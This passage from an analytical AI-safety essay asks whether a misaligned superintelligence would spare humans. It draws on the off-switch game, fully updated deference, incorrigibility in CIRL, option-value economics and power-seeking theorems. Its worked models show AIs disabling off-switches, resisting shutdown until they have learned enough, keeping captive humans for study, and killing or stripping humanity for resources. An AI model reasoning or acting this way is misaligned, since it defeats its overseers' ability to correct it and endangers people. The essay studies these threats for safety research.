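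The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes this objection in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk and Other Recent Elon Musk Things*. He asks whether people are as interesting as every alternative, including whatever the AI could do with the energy elsewhere in the universe. Musk had said that robots would be less interesting than people because they are all the same, and Mowshowitz replies that an AI that cared about this could make varied robots. He adds that an AI could most easily answer the question of where humanity is going if the answer were "nowhere".

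Yudkowsky and Soares reach the same conclusion in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their book. They argue that a superintelligence that valued truth above all else would kill us, because happy, healthy and free people aren't an efficient way to produce truths.

### Fruit flies

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied to Musk's original proposal in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He observes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but this rarely ends well for the flies. A curious AI might find human suffering more interesting than human flourishing. It might let half of us flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group, or keep us all in tanks and poke us to see what happens. Scientists have occasionally set up colonies of very happy rats, but they went back to less pleasant experiments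 once they had seen the results.

Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, vaporise the originals as unnecessary, and use the scans to run many rough simulations. It would eventually lose interest in those too and take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator. He also doubts that anyone could give an AI the right kind of curiosity. For example, an AI that wanted to know the position of every atom in the solar system might explore while it was weak, then empty the solar system once it could, because empty space is the easiest thing to know about.

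His prediction depends on how good the substitutes are. They lose different things:

- Records such as genomes, libraries and the contents of the internet take almost no resources to keep. But they leave out whatever nobody wrote down, including much of what chip engineers know.
- A sufficiently detailed brain scan would capture that knowledge too. What it would miss is anything the person would have learned or done later.
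- A simulation can supply that, and an AI could run it a thousand times over with different starting conditions. Living humanity produces only one history, at the rate of a year per year. The weakness of a simulation is that it may be wrong in ways its maker can't see.
- A captive group of real people would let the AI find those mistakes.

None of these is perfect, but an AI could use them all together, and living people outside the captive group would then add very little. They might have rare traits that the group lacked. A condition that affects one person in a million affects about 8,000 people now alive, and a random sample of a thousand would almost certainly miss it. But an AI could look for such people before it chose whom to keep. It could also learn from the wider population how very large societies behave, which it couldn't learn from a thousand captives. That seems to be the best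 remaining case for keeping a whole civilisation, and it holds only until the AI can simulate large societies reliably.

One reply in the LessWrong discussions was that people need such a tiny fraction of the available resources that an AI might keep us in case no model could ever fully match real humans. This is reasonable up to a point, since an AI would have to be extraordinarily sure of its models to put the chance of a useful error below one in 60 billion. It might also someday think of a question that it couldn't ask now, which is a reason to delay anything irreversible. The same doubt would apply to a model it had checked against a few thousand people in a shelter. But it could build that shelter much sooner than shelters for eight billion, so the rest of us would have to reveal enough to justify the extra delay. Another reply was that killing everyone while the AI was still new might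 benefit it more, by reducing its chance of being stopped, than studying us ever could.

An AI that kept people to study them would look after them only as well as its research required. It would hurt them if it wanted to know how people respond to pain. If it wanted to know how societies develop without interference, it might leave some people free, and it would presumably also let them have wars and famines. One participant in the discussion noted that an AI researching its own origins would want to reproduce historical conditions, and for most of history people lived short lives in poverty.

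### Letting a human decide

Besides being objects of study, people might know something about the agent's own goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose goal is to give a particular human whatever she wants, although it isn't sure what that is. When considering an action, the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the human its plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

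Let U be what the action is worth to her, counting the robot's being off as 0. Acting at once is worth the average of U, written E[U], over everything the robot thinks possible. If she knows U and chooses sensibly, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is then better than the robot's best alternative by

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This is another example of the value of information, where the information is the human's decision. Its value is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either well or badly. A robot that understands its situation would leave its off-switch alone, because the human will press it only when the robot would have wanted her to.

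Suppose a robot is considering an action worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. If the robot lets a perfectly informed human veto the action when it is bad, it gains 10 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise, so waiting has an expected value of 6.

Now suppose that she makes the wrong decision with probability e. She then blocks some good actions and allows some bad ones, and waiting is worth 6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e. The robot should still wait as long as e is below 0.4. The limit tightens as the robot becomes more confident:

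| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Robot waits if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 − 10e | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 − 10e | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10e | 0.01 |

In every row, the human is worth asking only if they are wrong less often than the robot would be if it went ahead without asking. When the robot is 99% confident, a human who is right 98% of the time is no longer worth asking.

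People are probably less likely to make a mistake when a lot is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore model a human who may misjudge an action that is only slightly good or bad, but who rarely misjudges a disastrous one. A robot gains more from asking her than it would if her mistakes were equally likely whatever the stakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues still don't think a robot should always defer to humans. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

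For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with average μ and variance σ², they show that

Δ = σ²r − |μ|c,

where r is how strongly her decision responds to U, on average, and c is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if something that knew nothing about U, such as a bolt of lightning, overruled it just as often. The first is what it gains because she does know something. As the robot learns what she wants, σ² shrinks towards zero, and that gain shrinks with it.

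The robot's designers could deliberately keep it uncertain, but that would make it less useful. They would have to give up more usefulness as the robot gained more possible actions, and a superintelligence would have a great many.

### A student that no longer needs the teacher

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this as an important limitation. If the robot had other sources of information, it might disable its switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

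MIRI has developed this into a general objection, the problem of fully updated deference. Suppose an AI is unsure which of three goals is the right one and believes that humans know. If its only choices were to pursue its best guess or to let humans take over, it might do better by letting them take over, even if they are less capable. But it can also watch humans until it knows which goal is right and then pursue that goal itself, more competently than they could. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist being shut down before it has finished learning.

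The same thing happens in the example with the 60% chance. If the robot can work out for itself whether the action is good, it gets 6 without a human, compared with 5.5 if it asks a human who is wrong one time in 20. The robot's uncertainty gave it a reason to find out what she wanted, and asking her was just one way to do that.

Trying to prevent this by making the AI believe that it can't learn the right goal from human behavior would also give it much less reason to let people decide, because their decisions are part of that behavior. If it believes that no evidence could show which goal is right, it will average over the possible goals and pursue the result as if it were certain.

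Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) introduces the dispute with a joke about an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. (CHAI is the Berkeley research group led by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper.) The AI isn't sure which colour that is, so until it finds out, it has a use for people and might question them very carefully.

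That AI has made no mistake by its own standards, although its designers clearly have. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a case in which the designers make a much smaller error. (The off-switch game draws on CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.) An AI can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that its designers got a sign wrong, so that it calculates the bad outcome as +54. The faulty AI always takes the risky action. The error therefore leads to the −50 outcome in 5% of all cases, which alone lowers the expected result by 2.5. Since the best possible result is only 2, people lose on average whatever instructions they give.

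Adding an off-switch doesn't help, because the faulty AI ignores it. The AI calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, and both are better than stopping. Its choice would be the same whichever value people told it to expect, so their orders give it no useful information. Carey finds that people do better if the programmers force the AI to obey the switch. They can then get 1 when the AI works properly and 0 when it doesn't, or 0.9 on average. But this fails if the AI can find a way round the switch. He concludes that an AI would reliably accept correction only if it were uncertain about everything that could matter, which he considers unrealistic.

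Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors proposed a way to design safe machines, and Carey questioned whether their design would survive a programming error. Applying their argument to a misaligned superintelligence raises a simpler problem. The robot in the off-switch game defers to the human because its goal already refers to what she wants, whereas a paperclip maximiser's goal doesn't. The maximiser can be uncertain about many things, such as how much iron an asteroid contains, but if it is unsure how many paperclips a factory will make, it learns from a human's veto only that she dislikes the factory.

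Suppose the action with the 60% chance is now worth +10 or −10 in paperclips, and that people veto half of all such actions regardless of how many paperclips they would yield. Waiting for their decision is then worth 1, compared with 2 for going ahead. Waiting could easily be worth less than 1, because people would be most likely to veto the plans that turned the most of their world into paperclips. If they blocked every good action and allowed every bad one, e would be 1 and waiting would be worth −4.

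An AI might try to do what its designers meant when they built it, without otherwise caring about them. It would then have reason to find out what they meant. But that is a fact about the past, and the evidence for it is in their brains, notes and code. Once the AI had scanned all of these, it would gain nothing by keeping the designers alive, and it would never have had much reason to keep anyone else alive.

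If an AI's goal depended on what people want at each moment, it would need to keep some humans alive and keep checking what they wanted in order to go on satisfying that goal. But the goal would give the AI no reason to prefer eight billion people with complicated and conflicting wishes to a few who always want the same easy thing.

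## Option value and the case for delaying an irreversible act

An AI that had scanned every human brain and could think of no further use for people might still discover one a thousand years later. Killing everyone before then might leave it worse off. Economists have studied choices like this since the 1960s, mostly about forests and rivers. According to their theory, an agent can have a reason to delay an irreversible act even if it doesn't care about what the act would destroy.

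### Paying to keep a choice open

Weisbrod (1964), in *Collective-consumption services of individual-consumption goods*, considered services that people need rarely and unpredictably and that would be hard to bring back after closing, such as hospitals and national parks. Suppose the private owner of a forest of giant sequoias can't cover his costs from ticket sales, so he closes it and sells the timber. Many people who never bought a ticket might have paid to keep the chance of visiting one day, but he had no way to charge them. Weisbrod called this willingness to pay "option demand". Krashinsky (1987) thought the analysis somewhat flawed because Weisbrod also assumed that the owner could charge each visitor the most that person would pay, which would leave options to visit with no value. Krashinsky kept the concept because real owners can't set prices like that.

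Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced a different idea, quasi-option value, and Claude Henry published a related analysis in the same year. Suppose a dam would earn 2 in the first period and 10 in the second. The valley it would flood earns nothing in the first period. In the second, there is a one in four chance that the valley proves to be worth 22, and otherwise it is worth 2, so on average it is worth 7. A planner who goes by the averages builds the dam at once and gets 12. But a planner who waits can find out what the valley is worth before deciding, and expects

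¼ × 22 + ¾ × 10 = 13.

Without the chance to learn, waiting would have been worth only 10. The difference of 3 is the quasi-option value, which is the value of information to a planner who hasn't yet flooded the valley. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains that, unlike the older kind of option value, it can't be negative and doesn't depend on disliking risk. Quasi-option value would therefore matter even to an AI that only wanted the largest expected number of paperclips.

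According to an OECD text on cost-benefit analysis, delay has option value only when three conditions hold together: uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to learn more. The planner would gain nothing by waiting if they already knew what the valley was worth, would never find out, or could drain the reservoir and restore the valley at no cost.

In their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business. Suppose a factory costs £1,000 to build and would earn £100 this year, then either £150 or £50 every year afterwards, with equal probability. At a discount rate of 10%, building it now is worth £100 on average, after costs. If the firm instead waits a year to learn which earnings it would get, and builds only if they are £150, the plan is worth about £295 today. The firm should wait, even though building now would be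 profitable on average. Dixit and Pindyck compare its position to owning a call option, the right to buy a share at a fixed price without having to do so.

Fisher argues that the two theories measure the same thing, because waiting is valuable only if the firm learns something, and learning is valuable only if it can still wait. But his algebra works only if the decision maker would have waited even without expecting to learn. In the dam example, Dixit and Pindyck's measure is 13 − 12 = 1, because it accounts for the 2 the planner gives up by not building at once. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, also distinguishes quasi-option value from the value of information in the decision as a whole. The distinction matters for the argument about humans because a positive quasi-option value leaves out what the agent loses by waiting, so it doesn't settle whether to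 wait.

### Does expecting to learn always favour waiting?

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proved that when a yes-or-no choice is between waiting and acting irreversibly, expecting more information can change the best decision from acting to waiting but never from waiting to acting, because information is useful only to someone who still has a choice. He found the same for a planner deciding how much farmland to turn into highways. The more the planner expects to learn before the next decision, the less land the planner should pave now.

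Expecting to learn more can sometimes favor the less flexible choice, as when someone is deciding how much to save. Saving is the more flexible choice because money spent this year can't be recovered, so a person who expects to know more about investments next year has a reason to save more now. But better information will also make the savings go further, so the same person can afford to spend more now. Epstein found that either effect can be larger, depending on how much the person wants to keep spending steady over time. If that preference is strong, expecting to learn more leads the person to save less.

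Narain, Hanemann and Fisher later concluded in *The Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and the Irreversibility Effect* that the incentive to stay flexible is more common than economists had recognised, though it fails for people who are very reluctant to shift spending between periods. A paperclip maximiser that cared only about the total number of paperclips wouldn't have this reluctance. Killing everyone is also a yes-or-no choice, so Epstein's first result applies to it directly as long as extinction is final.

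### Extinction as a final act

Turchin tells his imagined AI to put off every irreversible act because its understanding of the world will keep changing. Chakrabarti (2025) makes a similar argument in an update of the 2023 letter to a future superintelligence. The update repeats the original's point that an AI planning to turn whole planets into computers should expect to learn far more than it knows now. Chakrabarti also guesses that the AI might learn that human ways of handling information complement its own.

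Turchin also uses irreversibility to answer a standard objection to arguments like Pascal's wager, which rest on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. The objection is that every far-fetched reason to do something comes with an equally far-fetched reason not to, so the two cancel out. An AI might have an undiscovered reason to keep humans, but it might also have an undiscovered reason to kill them. Turchin replies that an AI that spares humans can still kill them later, whereas one that has killed them can't undo it. This reply holds if killing them would be just as easy later. But it shows only that sparing them leaves more choices open, and to justify waiting, those choices must be worth more than what the AI loses by it.

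A two-period model, which doesn't come from any of these works, illustrates that comparison. Destroying humans now yields D = 100. If the AI waits one period, it learns whether they are useful. With probability p = 0.01, living humans turn out to be worth V = 200 to it. Otherwise it destroys them then, having lost c = 0.5 by waiting.

| | Humans prove useless (99%) | Humans prove useful (1%) | Expected result |
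|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy now | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Wait | 99.5 | 200 | 100.505 |

Waiting is better whenever

p(V − D) > (1 − p)c.

Here the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.495, so the AI waits. It would wait as long as the chance that humans prove useful was above about half a percent. If it lost only a tenth as much by waiting, a chance of one in 2,000 would be enough. The argument works even if the AI doesn't think highly of humans or have a particular use for them in mind.

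But the AI in this model still kills everyone in the second period 99 times out of 100, so its uncertainty gives humans a delay and a 1% chance of surviving after that.

A superintelligence also has little reason to keep everyone alive during the delay. Hanemann warns that some conclusions about option value change when development can be partial, and a superintelligence could certainly kill some people and keep others. Epstein's planner should pave less farmland when more information is on the way, because paving is irreversible. But a human population could regrow after most of it was killed. A thousand survivors whose numbers doubled every 30 years would become eight billion in about 700 years. An AI that thought it might someday want a large human population could therefore keep that option open by preserving a small one, unless it might need the large one at short notice.

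### Making humans again

For a superintelligence, even killing everyone might not be final. Suppose it could destroy humans now and make new ones later at a cost of k if they turned out to be useful. Remaking them would leave it with V − k. If that is more than D, it would do so, and waiting would be better only if

pk > (1 − p)c.

With k = 10, the left side is 0.1 and the right side is still 0.495, so the AI no longer waits. The other values in the model are unchanged in this table:

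| Cost of remaking humans (k) | Expected result of destroying now | Expected result of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100.9 | 100.505 |
| 49.5 | 100.505 | 100.505 |
| 80 | 100.2 | 100.505 |
| 100 or more | 100 | 100.505 |

In the last row, remaking humans would cost at least as much as the AI stood to gain from them, so extinction is final in practice and the original model applies. Otherwise, the option value of keeping humans alive is at most the cost of remaking them, because the AI could remake them if they proved valuable. If k is 10, the option value is at most 10, whether humans might prove to be worth 200 or a billion.

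This is a serious problem because arguments from unknown future uses usually rely on V being enormous. Turchin makes the problem worse by giving the AI a fallback. If it must kill people, he asks it to do so reversibly, by freezing their brains or at least scanning them, so that it can bring them back when circumstances change. He suggests that it could upload human minds before destroying civilisation and recreate Earth later, when resources are less scarce, and he estimates that a few milligrams of advanced computing material could hold the information about humans. This would be much better for us than permanent extinction, but an AI that could do it would have much less reason to delay killing people.

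On the scale of the AI's whole future, k could be far smaller than c. Suppose the AI eventually used one star's entire output to remake and house humans. By Ord's estimates, this would be about one part in 10²⁰ of the starlight it could reach. Delaying its expansion by a month to shelter people now would lose it about one part in 60 billion, more than a billion times as much. If re-creation were reliable and the AI could wait until its expansion was well under way, it would do better to kill everyone and remake them later, even if it were certain to need them.

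Some of the option value could still remain, depending partly on how the AI learns. According to Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, Arrow and Fisher's original argument is about information that arrives with time, whether or not the land is developed. The re-creation model likewise assumes that the AI finds out whether humans are useful even if it has killed them. This is plausible if the AI learns this from its own research or from something it encounters in space. But if it could learn this only by having living humans around, killing them would prevent it from ever finding out that it should re-create them. Keeping a small captive population would probably be enough to avoid this.

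The other assumption is that re-creation works. Suppose it might turn out to be impossible, and that the AI wastes nothing in finding this out. With V = 200 and k = 10, waiting is the better choice only if the chance that re-creation is impossible is above 44%. But if humans might prove to be worth a million, a chance of about one in 25,000 is enough. A very large V therefore does matter to an AI that isn't sure it could bring people back.

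An AI that has only just seized power might have good reason to doubt that it could recreate humans from stored data, since nobody has ever done so. It would need a substitute for the womb and a way to raise the first children. The 2023 letter asks any AI determined to kill everyone to first make sure it can bring them back. A cautious AI would have its own reasons to do this, and might spare people until it had succeeded. But it could test the method by making a few people and watching them grow up, which would take decades, not millennia. If the test succeeded, the AI would no longer have this reason to wait.

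### What re-creation would lose

Genomes and libraries would be enough to make new humans but not to restore anyone's memories, so the new humans would not be the same people. Turchin argues that each person holds unique information that might be almost impossible to reconstruct after death. He counts even ordinary deaths as irreversible losses and advises the AI to find cures for them.

Option value is a stronger objection to killing people quickly than to replacing them with scans. To remake particular people, the AI would first have to reach them and scan their brains, and Greenblatt thought this would delay it about as much as moving them into shelters. It would then gain very little by killing people before it had scanned them properly. But it would need a reason to expect to want particular people and not just humans in general. One possible reason, which Chakrabarti offers, is that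 a few people among billions produce ideas far outside the usual range. If nobody can tell in advance who they will be, an AI interested in such ideas would want a large population, though it wouldn't have to be the present one.

Trust would be harder to restore. Chakrabarti repeats the original letter's warning that resurrected humans would be much less inclined to trust the AI that had killed them. If the AI needed their willing cooperation, this distrust could lower their value below V, which has the same effect in the model as a higher k. But people who had lived through a takeover and years under guard wouldn't be very trusting either. The AI could also make new people without the old memories and tell them a false history. Trust gives the AI a reason to spare humans only if survivors would be noticeably more cooperative than resurrected or newly made people.

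Re-creating humans would also break the continuity of human history. People learn much of their culture from other people, including a great deal that nobody has written down, and the first re-created generation would have no human parents to learn from. It might grow into a society quite unlike ours. An AI that later wanted to know how our civilisation would have developed on its own could no longer find out by watching it, although it would still have the records up to the interruption. This is a reason to preserve humans only if the AI wants the answer enough to justify leaving the civilisation running in the meantime. For most other uses of humans, such as having them work or answer questions, an interrupted history seems to be a minor defect.

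### When the learning stops

One reader answered the 2023 letter in the role of an AI that wants to fill the universe with squiggles and doesn't care about people. This AI would probably keep humans in some form while it was unsure whether they were useful, since doing so would take few resources. But its first priority would be to work out the best strategy, which it would eventually be able to do. After that, it would keep humans only if they helped it make squiggles.

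The reply is that the AI has a reason to wait, but that this reason may not last. The two-period model can't show this, because the AI in it learns everything at once. Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that humans have some use, and that if they do, the AI has a 50% chance of finding it in any given century. Finding it would again be worth an extra 100, extinction is irreversible, and each century of waiting loses the AI 0.1. The AI has a 0.5% chance of finding a use in the first century, so waiting that long is worth 0.5. If it keeps finding nothing, a second century is worth about 0.25 and a third about 0.125. A fourth would be worth only about 0.06, less than the AI would lose by waiting, so it kills everyone after three centuries if it still hasn't found a use for them.

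If it lost only a thousandth as much by waiting, it would give up after 13 centuries. Reducing the loss a thousandfold therefore gives humans only another thousand years, because each unsuccessful century halves the value of continuing to look. A superintelligence might also search much faster, which could reduce these centuries to years or days.

As a partial answer, Turchin suggests that a young AI would do better to spare people and wait until it is the size of a galaxy to work out every possible use for them, since this could take a lot of computing power. That would make sense if sparing people took fewer resources than working out their uses. But before acting, the AI would only need enough confidence that any remaining use was too unlikely, or too easy to replace, to justify the delay. Since the delay would lose it about a quarter of a galaxy, it would be worth using a lot of computing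 power to reach that confidence.

The squiggle-maker's reply overlooks that an AI can't discover everything in the universe by thinking alone. Even if it understood humans perfectly, it might find something a billion years later that gave them a use it could not have predicted. Turchin advises the AI to put off irreversible acts until it has either finished improving itself or completely explored the universe, whichever comes first. Exploring the universe would take billions of years, but the AI might finish improving itself much sooner, so the protection could end early. It would be better to advise the AI to wait for both. However, by the time it made such a discovery in a distant galaxy, it would have had ample time to perfect re-creating humans and would have plenty of stars to spare, so it could make them then.

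## How keeping options open can count against humans

Turchin advised an AI to spare humans because killing them can't be undone. But sparing them has permanent effects too. The AI can still use the Earth's matter later, but it permanently loses the galaxies that recede out of reach during the delay, about one every four months. Humans left free might also switch the AI off or build a rival that defeats it, which would leave it with almost no options.

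Several researchers have tried to prove general results about how agents choose between actions that leave them with more or fewer options, mostly to find out whether AIs would seek power.

### Counting the futures an agent can reach

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) consider an agent that moves between a finite number of states. A reward function gives each state a number for how much the agent wants to be in it. They ask which actions would be best under most reward functions, without assuming a particular one.

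Suppose a patient agent has to settle permanently in one of three places. If it turns left, it reaches X, where it is switched off. If it turns right, it reaches a second junction and can choose between Y and Z. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to the three places. X gets the highest reward in two of them, so turning right is best in the other four. The same is true of any three different numbers.

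Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

power = (1 − γ) ÷ γ × average of [V − R].

Here γ is the discount factor, V is the total discounted reward the agent gets by acting as well as possible from that state, and R is the reward for the state itself. The formula subtracts R because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step. If each place's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the power at X is ½. At the second junction it is ⅔, because the larger of two such numbers is ⅔ on average. With three places to choose from, it would be ¾.

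The general theorem applies when one branch contains a copy of another, meaning that swapping the labels on some states turns every future on the smaller branch into one on the larger branch. If a reward function favours the smaller branch, swapping its rewards in the same way produces one that favours the larger branch. So for any reward function, at least as many reshufflings of its rewards favour the larger branch as favour the smaller one. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) strengthens this for an example in which the agent can be switched off or settle in one of three other states. At least three-quarters of the reshufflings in that example favour avoiding the off state.

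Agents don't always choose the branch with more options, even by this reasoning. In one of Turner and colleagues' counterexamples, the route that keeps more places reachable is a detour for most reward functions, so the agent takes it only a third of the time.

Part of the theory seems to favor keeping humans alive. Turner and colleagues suggest that a robot crossing a room would tend not to break a vase straight away, because it would then lose every future in which the vase is whole. Killing everyone would also remove every future in which humans are alive. But unlike breaking a vase, it would open up futures that the AI would lose if it waited.

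A small example, which isn't from their paper, shows how much depends on how many options each choice leaves open. Suppose an AI that spares humans can later either keep them permanently or kill them. If it kills them now, it reaches a quarter of a galaxy that it would otherwise lose, and it can use those stars in any of three ways. That makes five possible endings. If rewards are assigned to the endings at random, killing humans now leads to the best one three times in five. If the AI could use the stars in only one way, there would be three endings, and sparing humans would lead to the best one two times in three.

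The mathematics does not determine how many uses of a quarter of a galaxy to count as different. But there are far more ways to arrange billions of stars than to arrange one planet's population, so a simple count of physical possibilities would favour killing everyone.

The theorem also counts only the futures that the agent can reach. Imprisoning someone removes most of their options but may not remove any of the jailer's. Human options would matter to the AI only if they gave it more to choose from. Turner and colleagues mention earlier work in which agents designed to increase a person's influence over their surroundings behaved helpfully, but the theorem is about agents increasing their own influence. They conjecture that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but acknowledge that nobody yet understands when seeking power, as they define it, leads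 an agent to disempower others.

### Stripping a region the agent doesn't care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model the conflict over resources in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They divide the universe into regions, one of which might be where humans live. At each step, an agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each. Some actions use up resources and others produce more. The agent scores the final state of each region and chooses the plan with the highest total score. If it would give a region the same score whatever happened there, it is indifferent to that region.

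They then compare the best the agent can do without taking resources from that region with the best it can do by taking them. Suppose some sequence of actions there replaces all the resources it uses and produces extra, which the agent could use to get a higher score elsewhere. Then every optimal plan takes resources from the region, because even the best plan that takes none scores lower than one that uses the extra. The result also holds for an agent that cares slightly about the region, as long as it gains more elsewhere than it could lose there.

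This proves that the agent will take something, but that could be a small tax or the proceeds of trade. To show that the agent would strip a region almost completely, Benson-Tilsen and Soares rely on an example they call the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn any 0 or 1 to gain a unit of energy, but this ruins the bit permanently. It can also spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1.

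Suppose the humans' region has 100 unburned bits, and the regions the agent cares about have 100 bits, all set to 0. If the agent left the humans' region alone, it would have to burn 50 of those bits to change the other 50, and would finish with 50 of them set to 1. If it burned the humans' whole region instead, it could finish with 100, and if it spared ten of the humans' bits, it would finish with 95. Every two bits it spares could have given it one more 1, so as long as there are enough 0s elsewhere, it burns all of the humans' bits or all but one.

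An agent that did care about the state of the humans' region would also interfere with it, turning as many bits as it could into 1s regardless of what the inhabitants wanted.

The example omits the possibility that a region is more useful intact. Suppose the humans' region also produced a unit of energy every ten turns, but only while none of the region had been burned. The agent could burn one bit of the region per turn, so stripping it would take 100 turns. If the agent had no urgent use for the energy, it would collect what the region produced for as long as possible, then burn everything in the last 100 turns. An agent that knew when its plans would end would therefore have no reason to spare a living population as that time approached, however productive the population was.

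In the model, the agent would also leave the region alone if stripping it used more resources than it produced, or if the agent had nothing left to improve elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think the first condition is implausible for Earth, partly because its biomass holds so much energy. But Christiano called this one-time gain a rounding error, and the Sun gives off as much energy in roughly 40 millionths of a second. A young AI with few solar collectors might still want to burn the biomass.

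Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model makes no allowance for uncertainty. The agent knows in advance what every action will do, so it can't discover an unexpected use for humans, and waiting has no option value. They accept that this comes close to assuming omniscience. The model also treats the agent as separate from the regions it acts on, which makes it awkward to include the danger that humans might destroy the agent. Including uncertainty could strengthen the case for sparing humans, while including that danger could weaken it.

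### Whether the critics help the case for preservation

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, is sceptical that instrumental reasoning pushes most agents towards power. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are chosen at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices she would probably make. In a single decision between two acts, she is as likely to prefer one as the other. He finds no general bias towards survival, better technology or more resources. For example, if Sia wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would delay the delivery.

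He finds three weaker tendencies. Sia would tend to keep her present desires, to choose acts that give her more choices later, and to choose acts that leave less to chance. The third tendency can be small. In his illustration with three acts, she is about 38% likely to choose the one that leaves least to chance and 29% likely to choose the one that leaves most.

This last tendency could count against humans, because a free civilisation is harder to predict than a dead one. But Gallow points out that keeping a powerful new agent running may also leave a great deal to chance. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, another reply to these theorems, Thorstad (2026) reports Gallow's argument that disempowering humans might close off options by leaving Sia with fewer agents to interact with. Gallow also distinguishes preserving an option from making it as safe as possible, so an agent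 that likes having choices needn't remove every small threat to them.

These considerations do favour preservation, but only weakly. A few captive humans, or newly built AIs, would also give Sia someone to interact with. Random desires also don't describe the agent in question. Since Sia's desires are about whole worlds, she would almost certainly prefer some worlds with humans to others without them, or the reverse. If she happened to want humans alive, she would have a final reason to spare them, not an instrumental one.

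Thorstad argues that even if power would help with nearly any goal, it doesn't follow that an agent would disempower humanity to get it. Money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he knew he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he repeats a complaint that such arguments imagine an AI clever enough to defeat humanity but too foolish to understand why it shouldn't. He notes that language models already reproduce many human moral judgements.

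That is a reason to doubt that a misaligned superintelligence is likely. An agent that gives no weight to human welfare by definition lacks the scruples that stop Thorstad from robbing the bank, however well it understands them.

His other main objection is more relevant because it challenges the idea of counting options at all. He imagines engineers replacing the off state in Turner and colleagues' example with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states that the agent could move between but never leave. If the network is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in, so it would be easy to make an AI safe. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike, then the number of states doesn't tell us what the agent will do.

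The same objection applies to the earlier galaxy example, where killing humans looked better or worse depending on how many uses of the stars counted as different. It also undermines any argument for preserving humans based on the many different futures a living civilisation might have, because an agent that cared equally little about all of them would have no use for the variety.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence. He thinks the earlier theorems assume too much about the agent's goals or situation, and he tries to avoid those assumptions. He concludes that power is a convergent goal to some extent, but that we often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its final goals. He expects instrumental convergence to be most useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good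 chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

A superintelligence that might take over the world is such an agent, so Tarsney's exception gives some support to the usual worry about takeover. But once it has taken over, it might keep nearly absolute power whether it spares humans or kills them. Each choice would close some futures and leave others open. Its decision could easily depend on what it wants rather than on which option gives it more power.

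The critics weaken the argument that almost any superintelligence would strip the Earth. But their doubts, like the low estimates of what a superintelligence would give up by sparing us, affect only C in the preservation test. They don't show that living humans are more useful than their substitutes.

### What one more species is worth to a drug company

None of these results shows how much an option is worth. Economists have tried to estimate this in a similar case, where someone has to decide whether to keep a species that has no known use but might turn out to have one. In the early 1990s, many conservationists hoped that drug companies would pay to protect rainforests, since an unexamined plant might contain a valuable medicine. In *Valuing Biodiversity for Use in Pharmaceutical Research*, Simpson, Sedjo and Reid (1996) calculated how much it would be worth paying to save one more species.

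In their model, companies look for λ new products a year. For each product, they test one species after another until they find one that works. Each species has a probability p of working, a test costs c, and a success earns R. If there are n other species, saving an extra one is worth

(λ ÷ r) × (pR − c) × (1 − p)ⁿ,

where r is the discount rate. The last term is the probability that all the other species fail, because the extra one is needed only then. The middle term is what the companies can expect to gain by testing it. Dividing by r adds up the value of all future years.

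Simpson and his colleagues assumed 250,000 species of plants, about 10.5 searches a year, earnings of $450 million from a success, $3,600 for a test and a discount rate of 10%. They then chose the value of p that made an extra species worth as much as possible. It came to about $9,400. The formula gives these results for other values of p, and for a species that is the only possible source:

| Chance that a species works | Value with 250,000 others | Value as the only possible source |
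|---|---|---|
| 1 in 125,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 1 in 83,333 | $9,400 | $189,000 |
| 1 in 50,000 | $3,800 | $568,000 |
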